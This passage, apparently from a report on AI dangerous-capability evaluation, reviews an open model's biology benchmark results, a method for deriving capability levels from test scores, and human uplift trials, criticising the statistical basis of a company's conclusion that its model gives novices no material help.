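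Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), from November, takes a similar approach to a much larger open-weight model. The company rates Beam's risk as "Limited" for biological weapons, chemical weapons, loss of control and cyber offence. By its definition, this means that Beam doesn't materially expand the threats compared with similar open models. Its report compares Beam with 12 others on biology tests:

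| Test | Beam's score | Beam's rank among 13 models |
|---|---|---|
| Human pathogen laboratory knowledge | 61.0% | 1 |
| Virology laboratory knowledge | 52.0% | Joint 3 |
| Molecular biology | 48.5% | 8 |
| Advanced biology problems | 37.9% | 8 |
| DNA design by an agent | 82.1% | 11 |

Some of the spread is due to chance, since the top five models on the pathogen test are within one point of each other and the DNA test has only ten targets. Still, an evaluator who had predicted Beam's pathogen result from its middling rank in molecular biology would have missed that it scored highest in the group.

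The pathogen test also shows the weakness of a relative standard. All 13 models beat the human experts' reference score of 31%, so a new model can add little to the existing risk and still have a great deal of dangerous knowledge.

### From a score to a hazard

Even with a perfectly predicted score, an evaluator still has to work out what somebody could do with the model. Irregular, which builds security tests for AI models, describes one way to start in *Deriving Capability Levels From Evaluation Results*. It plots a model's success rate against task difficulty and finds the difficulty at which success falls to a cut-off chosen in advance, such as 10%. This gives a capability level, which the evaluator then compares with the requirements of a particular threat.

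A threat usually has several routes, each with its own required skills, and a model poses the risk if it meets all the requirements of any one route. In Irregular's example, a model that can only write deceptive emails is no danger to a large company's network by itself, but it could become one if it also had basic skill at exploiting flaws and moving between computers.

Predicting each skill separately isn't enough to estimate this risk. Suppose a route needs three skills and the model has a 16% chance of reaching the required level on each. If the chances are independent, the chance of reaching all three levels is 0.4%. But if the predictions tend to be wrong together, because the model may be stronger overall than its known scores suggest, that chance could be as high as 16%.

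The most direct evidence about hazards comes from trials in which people attempt a task with and without a model. *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* measures the difference with an uplift ratio, the performance of people with AI divided by the performance of people without it. In one Anthropic trial it surveys, on a virus-reconstruction task, the ratio was 1.32 for Claude Sonnet 3.7, 1.82 for Claude Opus 4 and 1.97 for Claude Opus 4.5. These results fit the idea that uplift rises with general capability. The ratio also depends on the task, since it was 2.5 for Opus 4 in another Anthropic trial, on drafting plans to acquire bioweapons.

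The survey's nine ratios, from five studies with different tasks, are too few to fit the forecasting formula that *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* proposes. The paper also suggests a low standard for proxy tasks, under which a proxy qualifies if it explains 25% of the variance in performance on similar tasks. Such a proxy reduces the uncertainty by only 13%.

Laboratory work may be a harder test than planning. In a randomised trial that Hong and colleagues published in February 2026, 153 novices attempted biology laboratory tasks, some with language models from mid-2025 and some with only the internet. Four of the 77 novices with language models (5.2%) completed the core sequence of tasks, compared with 5 of the 76 without them (6.6%).

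The trial is good evidence against a very large effect but not against a moderate one. With so few completions, the models could have made success anywhere from about a fifth as likely to nearly three times as likely. By a rough calculation, groups of this size have a 95% chance of detecting a fivefold increase, the smallest effect that *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* suggests planning for. An 80% chance of detecting a doubling would take about 320 people per group.

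Reflection AI's own trial was much smaller and involved no laboratory work. Twenty people without a scientific education spent five hours planning how to reconstruct the 1918 influenza virus. Ten used Beam and ten used Kimi K3, another open model. Nine of the Beam group and eight of the Kimi group scored zero. One Kimi user scored 56, about 85% of that group's total.

Reflection AI concludes that neither model gives novices material help. Its data are too weak to support this conclusion, because it had no comparison group without AI, and two non-zero scores out of ten are compatible with a true rate of non-zero scores as high as 51%. The outlier also matters more than the median of zero when assessing a hazard, because one capable user may be enough to cause harm.

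Newer models know more and can work through longer tasks, so they might help novices diagnose failed experiments that defeated people using mid-2025 models. But if the main obstacle is manual skill or access to equipment, newer models might score higher on written tests without changing the laboratory result. Reflection AI says it has begun laboratory trials for more capable models. Until results from such trials are available, a forecast of laboratory uplift for a 2026 model has to extrapolate from older models, and the only laboratory result described here is a difference of one person.
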